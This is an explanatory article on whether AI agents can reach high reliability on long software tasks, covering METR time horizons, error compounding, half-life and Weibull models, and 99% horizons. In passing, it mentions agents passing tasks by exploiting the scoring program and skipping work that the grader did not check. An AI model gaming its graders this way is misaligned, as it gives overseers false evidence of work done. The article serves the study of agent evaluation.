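# Whether AI agents can reach several nines of reliability, and how long a software task that would let them finish

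## Task length, success rates and nines

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. Software engineers use agents for anything from one-line repairs to whole programs. An agent's reliability is the share of these tasks it completes correctly, which falls as the tasks get longer. The faster it falls, the less work engineers can hand over without having to redo it.

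In one task from the field's best-known test set, an engineer receives data files in one layout, along with examples of the same data in another, and has to write a Python script that converts the first into the second. The engineer must infer the conversion rules from the examples. Skilled people take 56 minutes to complete the task, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025).

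An agent does the same job in steps. A step is one action together with the reasoning that leads to it, such as opening an example file or running a first draft of the script. An error is a step that goes wrong in a way that would spoil the result if left uncorrected, and the per-step error rate is the chance of an error at any one step. Suppose the agent looks at three files and concludes that every date puts the day first, when a fourth file has the month first. If it later runs the script on the fourth file and notices the mismatch, it needs only a few extra steps to fix the error. If it submits the script with the wrong rule, the scoring program rejects the output and the agent has failed the task. Failure therefore refers to the whole task, and many errors never lead to one. Kwa and colleagues note that very few tasks in the test set penalize a single mistake.

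Agents also fail for reasons other than writing incorrect code. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and classed half as giving up too early. They attributed seven to faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic and six to poor planning or a poor choice of tool. GPT-4, an older model, most often failed by repeating an action that hadn't worked (12 of 31 failed runs).

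### Why human time

Task length is the time a skilled person with little prior knowledge of the project would need to finish the task. The conversion script is a 56-minute task no matter how long an agent takes to finish it.

An agent's own running time would be a poor measure of task length. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and often write code in one go, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, the Berkeley research non-profit that produced the test set. Their speed also depends on which company hosts the model and on the software around it. And an agent stuck in a loop could run all night on a job that a person would finish in ten minutes, so a long run doesn't necessarily mean a hard task.

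David Rein, a METR researcher, gave another reason for measuring task length in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. Most tests of AI grade questions by how few people can answer them. By then, models could solve olympiad mathematics problems that very few people can solve, yet they often stumbled on errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein's intuition is that the time a task takes people who already have the expertise roughly tracks the number of actions it requires. Rein calls this idea "mushy", but if it holds, longer tasks give errors more chances to accumulate.

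The measured length of a task depends heavily on who is timed. METR's timings come from contractors with about five years of relevant experience who have never seen the project. Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories and found the contractors 5 to 18 times slower. On one issue the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor 81, and the reviewer would have accepted either repair without changes. The agents' results on these issues fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. A METR "two-hour task" therefore takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, but someone who knows the code may finish it much faster.

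### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. METR measures task length by how long people take. Its current test set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Typically about four people attempt each task against the clock, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an outside reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times so that one very slow person does not dominate the result. For example, times of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, where an ordinary average would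 give 75. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's value instead.

These lengths are rough. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. The lengths also leave out failed attempts, and in the original study only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on tasks of a minute or more. Kwa and colleagues think that leaving out failures makes the lengths of the longest tasks, if anything, too short. But they add that many contractors gave up for reasons that have little to do with difficulty, such as a payment scheme that rewarded moving on.

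METR then gives the model its tools and runs it six independent times on each task (the 2025 study used about eight runs), limiting the time and the amount of text the model may process in each run. A program scores the result. If a task yields a graded score, METR sets a threshold based on human performance, so every run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and re-score them.

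METR then fits a falling curve to the results, with task length along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. The curve is logistic, an S-shape when task length is on a logarithmic scale:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the task length, *p* is the chance of success, *h* is the task length at which that chance is one half, and β sets how steeply the curve drops. The fitting procedure finds the *h* and β that best match the agent's record. For an agent with *h* equal to two hours and β equal to 1, the formula gives a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. METR publishes two points from each curve, the 50% and 80% horizons, which in this example are two hours and 30 minutes. This fourfold gap is typical, as Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

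The smooth curve is a simplification, and real results are less regular. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so a rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They put the 50% horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at 4 minutes. Horizons have since grown so much that METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks give unreliable figures above 16 hours. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

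An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help with the mixed tasks but not with those it always fails. A user who could tell the groups apart in advance could give the agent only the tasks it reliably completes, and so get a success rate far above 50%, but the horizon figure doesn't show which tasks those are.

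### What counts as one task

By METR's rule, an agent that solves a thousand mathematics problems in a row, each of which would take a person an hour, has done a one-hour task a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task once. METR's tasks are meant to be coherent units of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces, whereas a thousand separate problems could be given to a thousand people at once. METR applies the same reasoning to searching ten million words of text for a few facts, because that work is also easy to divide. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In METR's research note of January 2026, one of the 2025 study's main authors accordingly describes the horizon as the amount of *serial* human labor that an agent can replace at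 a 50% success rate.

The rule keeps people from inflating an agent's time horizon by counting many small jobs as one long one, but errors still add up across those jobs. An agent that is right 99% of the time on one-hour problems will get about ten out of a thousand wrong, and if the customer needs all thousand to be right, it will almost certainly fail. Large projects often combine work that is easy to divide up with work in which each part depends on the last.

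### Nines, and what "99% reliable" can mean

Engineers often state high reliability as the number of nines in the success rate. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures.

| Success rate | Nines | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | one | 1,000 |
| 99% | two | 100 |
| 99.9% | three | 10 |
| 99.99% | four | 1 |

METR's published 50% and 80% horizons correspond to 5,000 and 2,000 failures per 10,000 tasks, both above the top of this table. Those rates are good enough where results are easy to check and a failed attempt does little harm, but not for other work. According to METR's January 2026 note, some tasks where mistakes have serious consequences and results are hard to check are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

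METR does not publish a 99% horizon, for practical reasons. The same note estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. An agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless. If 2% were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and the procedure would put every agent's 99% horizon at zero.

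"99% reliable" is ambiguous, and its possible meanings differ greatly. Suppose an agent works through a task in 200 steps that would take a person eight hours, and, for simplicity, that errors are independent and never corrected.

If 99% is the success rate for the whole task, the agent fails one such task in a hundred. If it is the rate per hour of human work, the agent has about a 92% chance of finishing an eight-hour task correctly. If it is the rate per step, the chance of finishing a 200-step task correctly is about 13%.

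The per-step rate is the most misleading of these. Steps vary in size, since one agent may write a whole file in a single action while another makes twenty small edits, so per-step rates for two agents are hard to compare. Agents also correct some of their own errors, so 13% may be far too pessimistic. A rate per hour of human work doesn't depend on step size, but it fully describes an agent only if the eighth hour is as risky as the first. Customers care about the rate for a whole task, but that rate means little without the task's length. An agent can be 99% reliable at picking out a shell script and hopeless at an eight-hour project. A time horizon always pairs a success rate with a task length.

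METR expects the 99% horizon to grow along much the same trend as the 50% and 80% horizons, but it has not measured this. That leaves open whether agents can succeed 99%, 99.9% or more of the time on software work that a person would recognize as a real task, and if they can, whether those tasks are minutes, days or months long.

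## How small error rates add up over a long task

The 13% chance of finishing a 200-step task at 99% per step comes from multiplying 0.99 by itself 200 times. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, and the agent never repairs an error. Its chance of getting through *n* steps is then

$$P(n) = p^n$$

Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and solving for *n* gives the number of steps the agent can manage at that rate:

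$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Per-step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% lets an agent finish a task about ten times as long, whatever overall success rate the user wants. When the per-step error rate *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*, so the number of steps at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by *e*, and cutting *e* to a tenth multiplies the number of steps by about ten. The last column shows that a 99% chance of finishing a 100-step task requires an agent that errs about once in 10,000 steps.

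Some people have taken this arithmetic as bad news for language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws the opposite lesson from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps to the task an agent can finish half the time, but raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 347. A test made of short questions would show the same small gain in both cases. Task length can therefore grow exponentially even as the gains in accuracy shrink. To go from 64 steps to 128 and then to 256, an agent's per-step accuracy has to rise from 98.9% to 99.5% and then to 99.7%.

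### A half-life in human time

Steps are hard to count because they differ in size and because retries add to the total. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that keeps failing and retrying can use eighty operations on a task that needs twenty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length by the time a human would need to do it. He assumes a constant failure rate, meaning that an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in the next minute of task length, however far into the task it is.

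Success then falls the way a radioactive substance decays, halving over each equal stretch of task length:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here *t* is the task length and *T*₅₀ is the half-life, which is also the 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour half-life succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

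This is the *p*ⁿ model with minutes in place of steps, so it can be used without knowing what the steps are. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is treated as one task, six ten-minute tasks, or one twenty-minute task and forty one-minute tasks. The horizon at success rate *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(0.5) times the half-life, so the ratio between the horizons at any two success rates is fixed.

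| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | With a two-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 39 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 1 minute 44 seconds |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 10 seconds |

Each additional nine of required reliability divides the horizon by about ten. Halving the agent's failure rate doubles every horizon in the table, which would explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons both doubled about every seven months.

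Ord tested the idea on METR's 2025 data by drawing an exponential curve over the logistic one for each of six agents. He judged that the exponential fitted roughly as well overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He preferred the exponential because it is simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. He compared the curves only by eye, and wrote that a formal statistical test was still needed.

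Ord also checked the constant failure rate against the two published horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. A constant rate predicts a ratio of 0.32, or an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Ord considered that close enough for one agent and such noisy data. But the 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, and a constant rate predicts about three times, so the 80% horizon is usually shorter than predicted. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A declining rate probably makes the 99% horizon even shorter than 1/69 of the 50% horizon, the constant-rate figure.

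### Following a plan without reasoning errors

Neither version of the model explains why an agent gets a step wrong when it knows how to do it. On a real task, an agent may fail because it lacks knowledge, chooses a bad plan, or carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues built a task that tests only how well an agent carries out a plan, which they call execution.

In one experiment, a language model received a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it was given a word and had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The given words served as the plan, and the dictionary supplied the knowledge. Each step was one look-up and one addition, far less than a coding agent does when it edits a file.

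The researchers tested seven open models from two families, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 steps, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would take 69 steps to fall to 50%. By the formula, a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without error implies a per-step accuracy of about 95.5%, so first-step accuracy was a poor predictor of later accuracy.

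The errors came from having to keep track of a running total while doing something else, not from the arithmetic. The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

Larger models lasted many more turns, and the gains showed no sign of shrinking with size, although Sinha and colleagues tested too few sizes per family to fit a scaling law. The extra knowledge usually credited to large models does not help on this task. Taking a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model helped only slightly.

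Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. The researchers named several words at once and asked for the new total. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion) failed when given more than six words per turn. The researchers then looked for the most words each leading reasoning model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. The last two columns below are calculated from their results using the *p*ⁿ formula.

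| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied per-step error rate | Implied steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 98 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 19 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 5 |

By this estimate, GPT-5 had reached four nines per step by 2025, on steps a schoolchild could do. Even so, a user who wanted the right total 99% of the time could have given it only about a hundred words. The implied rates are rough, because a reasoning model can notice and correct a slip before it answers, and the researchers ran the leading models only 20 to 50 times each. They also note that a model could in principle learn to add a long list in parallel instead of step by step, so they repeated the test with multiplying a chain of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. No model could multiply even two matrices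 without reasoning, but all of them improved substantially with it.

### Errors that breed errors

In the runs with one word per turn, accuracy fell as the turns went by because the models made new mistakes more often. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn on whether the model had changed its previous total by the right amount, so carrying an old mistake forward didn't count as a new one.

The drop in accuracy had two likely causes. The text the model had to read kept growing, and it contained more and more of the model's own wrong answers. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, but the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect, so long text alone was no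 longer much of a problem for them. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors, even in the largest models.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suspect it happens because language models learn mostly by predicting how a text continues. A record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Because the researchers planted the errors themselves, the experiment shows that errors cause further errors, rather than just occurring together in difficult runs.

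Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results over likely continuations. It may also be because the software deletes their earlier reasoning from the record, so they treat each turn afresh. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

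Other remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a lot, but this works only when the latest total is all that matters. Telling models to recheck their totals helped Gemma3 at first, until the extra text filled the available space. Rechecking barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

Reasoning protects less well against earlier mistakes when they were made on the problem the model is still trying to solve. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested reasoning models by showing them failed attempts at a problem and then asking for a new solution. Performance dropped by 10–20%, even when the models explicitly checked the earlier work. Models still tended to repeat errors of a similar structure when a label marked the old attempt as wrong. Leading models lost less than small open ones. A coding agent's work is more like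 this test than the running-total task, because the agent spends much of its time revising its own drafts.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in realistic work. They read annotated failures from three sets of agent tasks and estimated that the pattern appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). They warn that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

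### Where the assumptions mislead

The *p*ⁿ model assumes that every step is equally likely to succeed, that errors are independent, and that none are repaired. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, calls it "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The three assumptions don't all bias its estimates in the same direction.

When the steps in a task differ in difficulty, a forecast based on their average accuracy is too optimistic. Suppose an agent always gets 99 steps of a task right and gets one other step right half the time. Its average accuracy is 99.5%, and raising that to the 100th power gives a 61% chance of success, but the real chance is 50%. A forecast is also too optimistic if it uses per-step accuracy measured on short tasks when long tasks contain harder steps.

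*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, an online reply to Ord, proposes a rival model in which an agent completes a task if it can manage the hardest step. A longer task has more steps, so it is more likely to contain a very hard one. This leads to METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1, on which the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the same ratio Kwa and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model explains the 2025 data about as well as a constant failure rate does. Ord answered that his own model was a first approximation and that he expected something better to replace it. He suggested giving each step its own chance of success and multiplying these together.

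Differences in accuracy from one task to another have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent's per-step accuracy is 99.9% on half of its tasks and 98.1% on the other half, which averages 99%. If each task has 100 steps, the agent would finish about 90% of the easier tasks and 15% of the harder ones, or 53% overall. The formula gives only 37% when applied to the average accuracy. A forecast from average accuracy is therefore too pessimistic about long tasks when some tasks are much easier than others.

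The risk of failure per minute of human time also varies with the kind of work, so a half-life measured on one kind may be far off for another. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on tasks that take people from under five minutes to over two hours, with partial credit for unfinished work. Over that range, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing.

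Real errors come in clusters rather than independently. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the mistakes. In software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong when the previous step was correct and 40.4% when it was wrong. For agents operating a computer through a terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may occur because an agent on a hard task keeps going wrong for the same reason, but the planted-error experiment suggests that mistakes also make further mistakes more likely.

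A forecast from the average error rate is too pessimistic because many of the errors fall in runs that have already gone wrong. The software figures imply that, over a long run, about 4.8% of steps are wrong. At that rate, the formula gives a 25% chance of an error-free run of 28 steps, the average length of the software runs. But a run that starts well has only a 3.0% chance of a first error at each step, which gives it a 43% chance of finishing without one. If no error is ever repaired, the first error is enough to make the task fail, so any further errors it causes don't lower the success rate. They lower it only when the agent could otherwise have recovered.

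*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the independence assumption directly. It had 19 models do small jobs in simulated web services, first singly and then in linked chains of up to 20. If failures were independent, multiplying the success rates for the single jobs should give the success rate for the chain. This prediction was almost exactly right for chains of two jobs. For chains of 20, it was 41%, but the models achieved 74%, leaving out two groups of chains that hardly any model could pass.

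Part of that gap, however, comes from the grading. The scoring program checked only the final result and the earlier jobs it depended on, so agents could skip some of the work, and successful runs typically finished a 20-job chain in just 14 calls. Wan and colleagues attribute the rest to correlation, meaning that a model that succeeds at the early jobs in a simulated service usually succeeds at the later ones too. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

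Accuracy can also fall during a run, which makes a forecast based on early steps too optimistic. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports average per-step accuracy of 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third. At least some of that drop probably occurs after a first error.

The model assumes that agents never repair their errors, which makes it too pessimistic, sometimes by a wide margin. An agent that fixes nine in ten of its errors before they do harm can manage ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. How often agents recover depends heavily on the work. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents still solved the task in 72% of the cases where they had made a mistake, largely because failing tests and error messages exposed it. Agents operating a computer did so in only 19% of such cases.

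Agents often miss the chance to recover. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample included only failed runs, so it can't show how often repair succeeds, but the results suggest that a better check could have caught many of the errors.

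This problem affects Ord's half-life less than it affects a count of steps, because he fits the half-life to the results of whole tasks, where an error that the agent fixed in time doesn't count as a failure. Ord took the good fit of an exponential curve as indirect evidence that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes, but the fit alone isn't enough to conclude that. An agent that reliably fixed nine errors in ten would also produce an exponential curve, with a half-life ten times as long as if it fixed none.

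## Whether the failure rate stays constant as tasks get longer

The rule that the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon assumes a constant failure rate. Researchers have fitted two other curves to METR's results, each with a second adjustable number that lets the failure rate change with task length. All three curves are similar near 50% success but differ widely at 99%.

### Three curves and their conversions

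The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how long patients live or machine parts last. Written in terms of the 50% horizon *T*₅₀, it is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}$$

With *k* equal to 1, this is the constant-rate curve again. With *k* above 1 the failure rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. With *k* below 1 it falls. At *k* = 0.6, for instance, each doubling of task length lowers the failure rate by about a quarter. Solving for the task length at success rate *s* gives

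$$T_s = T_{50}\left(\frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln 2}\right)^{1/k}$$

METR's logistic curve, 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), has no failure rate built into it, because it describes how success drops as tasks get harder. But any falling success curve implies a failure rate, and when β is 1 or less, the rate implied by this one falls throughout. A March 2026 note by METR on its modelling assumptions gives the conversion:

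$$T_s = h\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The exponents 1/*k* and 1/β matter most at high success rates. With a constant failure rate, each additional nine divides the horizon by about 10. Under a Weibull curve, it divides the horizon by about 10 to the power 1/*k*, which is 46 when *k* is 0.6. The logistic curve does the same with β in place of *k*. A modest error in estimating *k* or β that has little effect on the 80% horizon can therefore change the three-nines horizon by orders of magnitude.

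### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's change of mind

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's results for leading language models, and did so again in February when METR released new data. Hamilton also fitted both curves to the results of METR's human contractors, whose attempts are likewise scored as successes or failures.

Every *k* was below 1. The leading language models mostly had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while the value for people was about 0.37. Newer models had much lower failure rates than older ones at every task length, but *k* showed no trend with model size or accuracy, so the shape of the failure-rate curve had not changed.

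For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* means a higher chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower chance on shorter ones. If a person and an agent both have a two-hour 50% horizon, and *k* is 0.37 for the person and 0.6 for the agent, the formula gives the person a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task and the agent 9%. On a two-minute task, it gives the person 86% and the agent 94%.

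Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, because they are better at correcting errors. That may be true, but an 86% success rate on two-minute tasks is oddly low for skilled professionals. Many of METR's contractors gave up for reasons unrelated to difficulty. If this also happened on short tasks, it would flatten the human curve and lower its *k*.

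The reanalysis persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since adding an adjustable number to a curve never makes its best fit worse. He was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. He had therefore expected it to have a low, human-like *k*, but its *k* was similar to that of other agents. He thought noise might explain this.

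A falling failure rate fits the results better than a constant one, but it is still unclear which falling-rate curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic for another seven, while the logistic fitted slightly better in a combined analysis. The two curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success but diverge outside that range. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter under the Weibull than under the logistic. He leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

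### One agent's 99% horizon

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, the latter calculated from other figures in METR's note. The 50% figure includes a correction from March 3, when METR removed a penalty on steep slopes that had made every fitted curve a little too flat. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

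These two horizons determine both two-number curves. The constant-rate curve can use only the first.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 3 h 51 min | 10 min 26 s | 1 min |
| Logistic (β = 0.60) | 1 h 10 min | 19 s | 0.4 s |
| Weibull (*k* = 0.49) | 1 h 10 min | 7 s | 0.06 s |

The 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost 90. The constant-rate figure is the least credible, because that curve is already off by a factor of more than three at the 80% horizon. The other two figures are closer together than Ord's factor of twenty, because both curves here pass through the same 80% point, while Hamilton fitted each curve to all the results. METR also fitted a Weibull curve to the full record of Opus 4.6, and from its figures, the 99% horizon works out to about 8 seconds.

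METR's shortest tasks take a person about a second, so the 0.4-second horizon in the last column is an extrapolation beyond the data and doesn't correspond to any real work.

Even the 99% figures depend heavily on a few failures on very easy tasks. METR fits the curve that makes the observed results most probable, so a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts about ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. Agents occasionally fail trivial tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

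METR showed the effect by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled. METR tried several other variations, and the last column of the table below applies the logistic conversion to each.

| Logistic fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
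|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected METR figures | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 19 s |
| Without the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 22 s |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 1 min 11 s |
| One slope shared by all models | 8 h 21 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 min 5 s |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | over 2 h | about 4 min |

Every change lowers the 50% horizon and raises the implied 99% horizon. Excluding the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the test set, cut the 50% horizon by 40% but barely changed the 99% horizon. METR attributed that drop mainly to a few long machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

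To compare the curves, METR hid one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the hidden results from the rest. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best. The Weibull curve, the ordinary logistic and a logistic with its success rate capped at 99.5% did about equally well. METR chose the cap because some research on human reliability puts people's failure rate on trivial tasks at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. The capped curve rules out 99.9% reliability on tasks of any length, yet it predicted the results about as well as the Weibull and ordinary logistic curves, which allow it.

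### Safer as it goes, or a mixture of tasks

METR's results can't show directly whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, because they record whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. A falling failure rate seems to suggest that it does, which could happen if most mistakes, such as misreading the instructions or choosing a bad approach, come early. But the failure rate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, and Hamilton points out that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in these data.

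A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern even if the agent's failure rate stays constant during each task. Suppose the agent has a half-life of 24 hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, and nobody can tell in advance which kind a task is.

Overall, the agent succeeds on 74% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. Success falls quickly at first because the agent is failing the tasks that don't suit it. By eight hours it fails almost all of those, and nearly all its successes are on tasks that suit it, where the risk is low. In the totals, the failure rate per hour therefore appears to drop steeply as tasks get longer. If that rate were constant and the agent still succeeded on half of two-hour tasks, it would succeed on 6% of eight-hour tasks instead of 40%.

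In this example, the mixture also shortens the 99% horizon for a task drawn at random to 51 seconds, half of what a constant rate would give. The horizon would be 21 minutes for someone who could pick out the suitable tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task can reveal a mixture. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task, six runs of the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. In METR's breakdown, they did so on about two thirds of tasks of roughly that length. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. If success depended only on task length and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have all succeeded or all failed, including those on very easy and very hard tasks, but 83% did. Much of the apparent randomness in a 50% success rate therefore comes from fixed differences between tasks.

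Agents might still become less likely to fail as they proceed, and GPT-5's early steps might have been the riskiest on the third of tasks where it had mixed results. But the running-total experiments and *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* both found that accuracy fell over a run. A mixture of tasks can make the overall failure rate fall with length even when the risk within each run is rising, and such a mixture is probably the main reason for the low values of *k*.

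Inaccurate task lengths lower *k* further. A task listed at ten minutes may take an hour, and an agent's failure on it then counts against ten-minute tasks. METR estimated the effect on Opus 4.6 by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to lengths with no noise. The adjusted Weibull horizons imply a *k* of about 0.66, up from 0.50, so noise could account for a third of this agent's departure from a constant failure rate. METR warns against relying on the exact correction. An equivalent amount of added noise sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

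### How much tasks of the same length differ

If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, "the 80% horizon" can mean two things. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty the typical horizon, and the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks the marginal horizon. The two are equal at 50%. At 80% the marginal horizon is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy tasks, where success is already close to 100%, can raise it. The marginal horizon is the one that matters to a user who can't tell which tasks are hard.

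Moss estimated each task's difficulty as well as its length, and found that the typical and marginal 80% horizons differed by roughly a factor of ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes. METR had published 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long.

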